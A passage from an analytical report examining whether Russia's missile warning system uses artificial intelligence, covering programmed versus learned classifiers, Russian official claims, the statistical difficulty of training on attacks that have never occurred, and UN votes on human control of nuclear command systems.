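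## Whether artificial intelligence is part of the system

Much of the confusion about whether Russia's missile warning system uses artificial intelligence comes from the term itself. It now usually refers to software whose rules a computer has derived from data. The software that misled Soviet duty officers followed rules that people had written. A modern warning system could also use rules derived from data, but there is no good public evidence that Russia's does, and most Russian claims about military AI concern other things.

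### Programmed rules and learned ones

Detection thresholds, orbit calculations and threat categories are programmed rules. An engineer chooses the threshold, the laws of motion determine the orbit, and someone decides how many missiles count as a "massive launch". Such a program can be wrong, as in July 1978, when a simplified outline of the protected area caused the system to mistake a Chinese test for an attack. But engineers can find the faulty rule and correct it.

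To build a learned classifier, engineers collect many labelled examples, such as infrared pictures marked "plume" or "sunlit cloud". The program then adjusts its internal numbers, of which a neural network may have millions, until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the rule that separates plumes from clouds, and it is hard to read afterwards. If the program makes a mistake, engineers usually have to add examples, train it again and check that it has not become worse at something else.

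The two methods overlap in practice. Soviet engineers also learned from data when they adjusted their programs after the false alarm of 1983, but they did the learning themselves and wrote down the result.

Official Russian definitions of artificial intelligence specify what a machine must do but not how. President Putin's decree of October 2019 on the national AI strategy defines AI as technology "capable of mimicking human cognition" and of doing intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Russian military dictionary describes devices that replace human intellectual activity by searching for, recognizing and analysing information, preparing recommendations and decisions, and automatically issuing commands. By the dictionary's definition, the Soviet warning computers of the 1970s were artificial intelligence, because they recognized trajectories and issued warnings.

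Russian specialists use *avtomatizatsiya* for automation and *intellektualizatsiya* for adding machine learning and related techniques. Journalists are less careful with these terms. In 2021 the news site Gazeta.ru wrote that the Granit, an anti-ship missile that entered service in 1983, had AI algorithms in its on-board computer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a survey of Russian-language sources by the American research organization CNA, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) warn that many people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand the field.

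A claim about AI in missile warning is of little use unless it identifies the task, and preferably the method and the data. Sergei Boev's "new algorithms", which he says assess an attack within seconds, may or may not use machine learning, and the same is true of the software that processes data aboard the Tundra satellites. The automatic mode that Viktor Khalin attributes to the command post in the Urals does not need machine learning, since a simple circuit could do the job.

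### What Russians have claimed since 2020

The reported use of AI closest to the warning chain is at the National Defence Command and Control Centre in Moscow, where alarms from the warning system presumably now arrive. Russian press reports in 2020 said the centre used AI to collect, select and analyse information and to support decisions. But the centre directs the armed forces as a whole, and the claim is not specific to its nuclear section or missile warning. Much of the AI's work could involve conventional operations and supplies.

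ISBU, another command system, is supposed to assess situations and propose actions to commanders. The military reportedly first tested it in the Tsentr-2019 exercise. In 2022 Zvezda, the defence ministry's media group, described how the Don-2N radar automatically detects warheads, passes data to the interceptors and offers options for action. But Don-2N is a Soviet design, and its automation is much older than the current interest in machine learning.

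Analysts of Russian defence policy say Moscow wants to use AI in early warning, among other fields, but they don't name a project. The best-documented upgrade to the network is a planned modernization of the Voronezh radars, which, according to Altair, will address interference and modify their power supply. A filter based on machine learning could help with interference, but so could many older techniques. Plans to use AI to guide missiles such as the Sarmat concern what happens after a launch order.

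Other statements are rhetoric. Putin said in 2021 that AI could bring a qualitative leap in Russian weapons. Alexander Nemchenko took the opposite view in *Искусственный интеллект или машинное обучение* (2023), a set of slides from a centre run by the foreign ministry's university and the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey. He called AI a media counterpart of Star Wars, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which he considered a bluff.

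Only one of the claims comes with a technical design. *Когнитивные региональные системы контроля воздушного пространства* (Khomyakov, Logvinov and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from a design bureau in Tula, proposes a learning module for the radar networks that detect aircraft and drones.

| Claim | Date | Status | Connection with missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supports the National Defence Command and Control Centre | 2020 | Reported as fielded | Alarms probably arrive there, but the claim is general |
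| ISBU proposes courses of action | 2019 test | Reported as tested | None shown |
| Don-2N detects warheads and offers options | 2022 | Fielded, probably with programmed rules | Direct |
| Russia wants AI for early warning | 2020s | Proposed, with no named project | Direct |
| Learning module for airspace radars, by Khomyakov and colleagues | 2025 | Proposed | A comparable task |
| AI will bring a leap in weapons, by Putin | 2021 | Rhetorical | None |
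| AI resembles Star Wars, by Nemchenko | 2023 | Rhetorical | None |

Secrecy could explain why the table lists no fielded learning system for missile warning. The concept for developing and using AI weapons that Russia adopted in July 2022 appears to be classified. But Russian manufacturers have good reason to advertise AI where they can, since Putin said that year that he wanted it in every state programme. Most likely, the table lists no such system because the assessment still runs mainly on programmed rules. It may include learned filters, but this is unconfirmed.

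### A proposal from airspace control

Khomyakov and colleagues note that operators in regional control centres face swarms of drones, jamming, bad weather, and birds that look like small aircraft on radar. The engineers propose connecting a computing cluster alongside the existing equipment. The cluster would receive the same radar data as the operators' workstations, look for patterns in flight paths, flag unusual events and forecast how the situation will develop. It would give the operators recommendations and a summary of the threats in order of priority.

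The cluster would leave the existing control circuits alone, so engineers could install it without stopping the system. The paper calls this a "second circuit of interpretation". It offers three versions, which use a central cluster of graphics processors, small processors near the radars, or cloud software. The possible processors it names include the A100 and H100 from the American company Nvidia, which has suspended sales in Russia.

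The paper describes a concept for a system that would first have to collect its training data, so it doesn't show how accurate the system would be. It is also inconsistent about the role of operators. It presents the module as an aid to them, but it calls AI the core of the new radar system and lists reducing the influence of the human factor among the benefits. No Russian results for a trained classifier of missile plumes or warhead echoes seem to be public, and the recordings needed to train one are presumably secret.

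Running a machine-learning module in parallel with the old software would also be the sensible way to introduce it into missile warning. Engineers could compare the two programs' results for years before anyone relied on the module. Agreement between them would not count as a second confirmation, because both would use the same sensor data.

Airspace control, unlike missile warning, also has a steady supply of recordings of real attacks, which come from regions under regular drone attack.

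### Learning to recognize something that has never happened

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on Russia, so nobody has a recording of one. This affects testing as much as training. If a program makes no errors on N independent examples, its true error rate, e, could still be as high as the value at which a clean result would happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − e)^N = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/N

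EKS satellites had detected 200 launches in trials by the end of 2019. A program that classified all 200 correctly could still misclassify about 1.5 per cent of similar launches. To show that it would miss fewer than one attack in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 recorded attacks. Without any recorded attacks, they cannot use this calculation to set an upper limit on the miss rate.

American test launches from California are the nearest real substitute for a large attack, but they normally involve one missile at a time. A real one would involve hundreds, launched from other places and in whatever weather there was at the time.

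Engineers therefore have to simulate attacks, and simulated data can teach a program to look for the wrong features. If every attack in the training set comes from a simulator and every harmless scene from a real satellite, the program could score perfectly by detecting the simulator, perhaps from noise that is slightly too smooth. It would then dismiss a real attack and mistake a simulated exercise for one. Inserting simulated plumes into real pictures, and simulating harmless launches too, would reduce the problem. The simulations would still depend on the engineers' guesses about how bright an American missile looks through cloud and how many would fly at once.

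The rarity of attacks also distorts a program's apparent confidence. Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of each kind of example, because otherwise it can score well by never reporting the rare kind. Its percentages then assume that attacks are as common as quiet days. To correct them, one has to multiply:

corrected odds = program's odds × (real odds ÷ odds in the training set)

In the invented quiet period from the comparison of sensors, the chance that an attack begins in a given hour is 1 in 100 million. If the program makes one judgment an hour and reports an attack with 99 per cent confidence, the corrected chance of an attack is about 1 in a million. In the invented crisis, where the chance per hour is 1 in 100,000, the corrected chance is about 1 in 1,000. An officer who saw only "99 per cent" on the screen would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

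Opponents also change their missiles. The United States plans to replace its Minuteman III with a new missile, the Sentinel, whose plume may differ in brightness and duration. A program trained on the old missile could misjudge the new one until engineers collected new examples. The orbit calculation used by radars does not have this weakness, because every coasting warhead follows the same laws of motion. A program trained to tell warheads from decoys would be especially vulnerable, because the other side designs the decoys and can keep their details secret. An opponent might also tamper with the training data. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports warnings from experts, including former military officials, that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems.

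### The case for a learned filter

These difficulties matter most for a program meant to recognize attacks. Sunlight on clouds is much easier to learn to recognize, because a satellite that looks down at the Earth records reflections every day. The labels are also reliable, because no attack has ever occurred and every plume-like spot in the archive was therefore either a known launch or something harmless.

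Such a filter could be valuable. The sensor in the invented example raises one false alarm in ten years. If a filter removed 90 per cent of its false alarms but also discarded 1 per cent of real attacks, the chance that an alarm is real would rise from 45 to 89 per cent in the crisis, but only from 0.08 to 0.8 per cent in the quiet period. The chance of detecting a real attack would fall from 95 to 94 per cent.

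The 1 per cent figure is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody can measure it without real attacks. The errors might also occur together. If the program classifies a plume above bright cloud as a reflection, it may do the same for every missile from that field, and the filter would discard the whole attack. The radars would still detect the warheads some minutes later, but there would be less warning time.

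A machine-learning program would also have to work alongside the existing rules, because it would make too many errors to replace them. Neural networks for air defence recognize targets with about 93 per cent accuracy. If satellites registered 2,000 aircraft using afterburners each day and a program mistook 7 per cent of them for missiles, it would produce 140 false detections a day.

The safest use of artificial intelligence would leave the alarm in place and add a note that it resembles past sunlight reflections, with pictures for comparison. This would give a duty officer a reason for doubt, which Stanislav Petrov largely had to supply himself in 1983. But officers might come to rely on the note, and an alarm without one would then look more credible than it should.

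Speed is a weaker argument for AI. According to Boev, the calculation already takes only seconds, and a better classifier would not shorten the wait for radar confirmation or the leaders' conference.

### What Russia has said about human control

Other nuclear powers have publicly committed to human control over nuclear decisions. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain go further, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". A computer that assesses an attack informs the decision without making it, so a fully automatic alarm would be compatible with the American and Chinese wording but hard to reconcile with the French and British.

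In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the resolution cites declarations from all but Russia. Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president but does not mention the computers that inform him.

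The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

| State | Commitment cited in the resolution | Vote |
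|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Against |
| China | The same, in a joint affirmation | Abstained |
| France and Britain | Human control of actions that inform and execute the decision | Against |
| Russia | None | Against |

A vote against the resolution therefore does not prove that a state wants machines to decide. Russia's delegate gave his reasons on 30 October, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He called the text premature and argued that the subject belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also objected that countries share no definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently.

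The objection about definitions is partly right, because under the Russian military dictionary's definition of AI, a pledge on AI would cover equipment from the 1970s. But this does not affect the Assembly's resolution, which demands human control of all these systems, whether or not they use AI. "Human control" is harder to define, because it could mean an officer's veto over an alarm or only his right to object to it.

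Delegates also voted separately on the paragraph about technical weaknesses, which mentions malfunction, intrusion, misleading outputs and biases that affect training data. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records 104 votes for that paragraph in the Assembly, 7 against and 47 abstentions. The paragraph had weaker support than the resolution as a whole.

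Russia is more openly favourable to military AI in general. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate opposed a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, as Russia had done in 2024. He said the draft promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks, and that AI in weapons can make errors and miscalculations less likely. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5. Klare notes that the United States, which had supported the 2024 version, also voted against the 2025 one because it feared a step towards centralized global control of the technology.

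Russia had also voted against a 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, joined only by Belarus and North Korea, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It officially holds that losing meaningful human control over such weapons would be unacceptable, but it resists binding rules. In 2022 its representatives argued at the UN that autonomous weapons are free of panic, prejudice and fear. Panic is also a danger in a warning centre, but a program that cannot panic can still fail to check whether a five-missile attack is plausible.

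Russian specialists disagree about full autonomy. Edmonds and colleagues found that they commonly believe an operator must stay in the decision cycle, but that some predict full autonomy is inevitable, partly because they expect the United States to adopt it. This evidence dates from 2021 and earlier and concerns warfare in general.

The question of AI in nuclear command came up again at the UN in 2026. On 19 October, India said that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026). This again leaves out the warning stage. A month later, a different UN committee adopted Russia's own draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026). Moscow evidently thinks some texts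 on AI are possible despite that disagreement. Its draft is about access to the technology and preventing monopolies, and it expressly excludes military uses.
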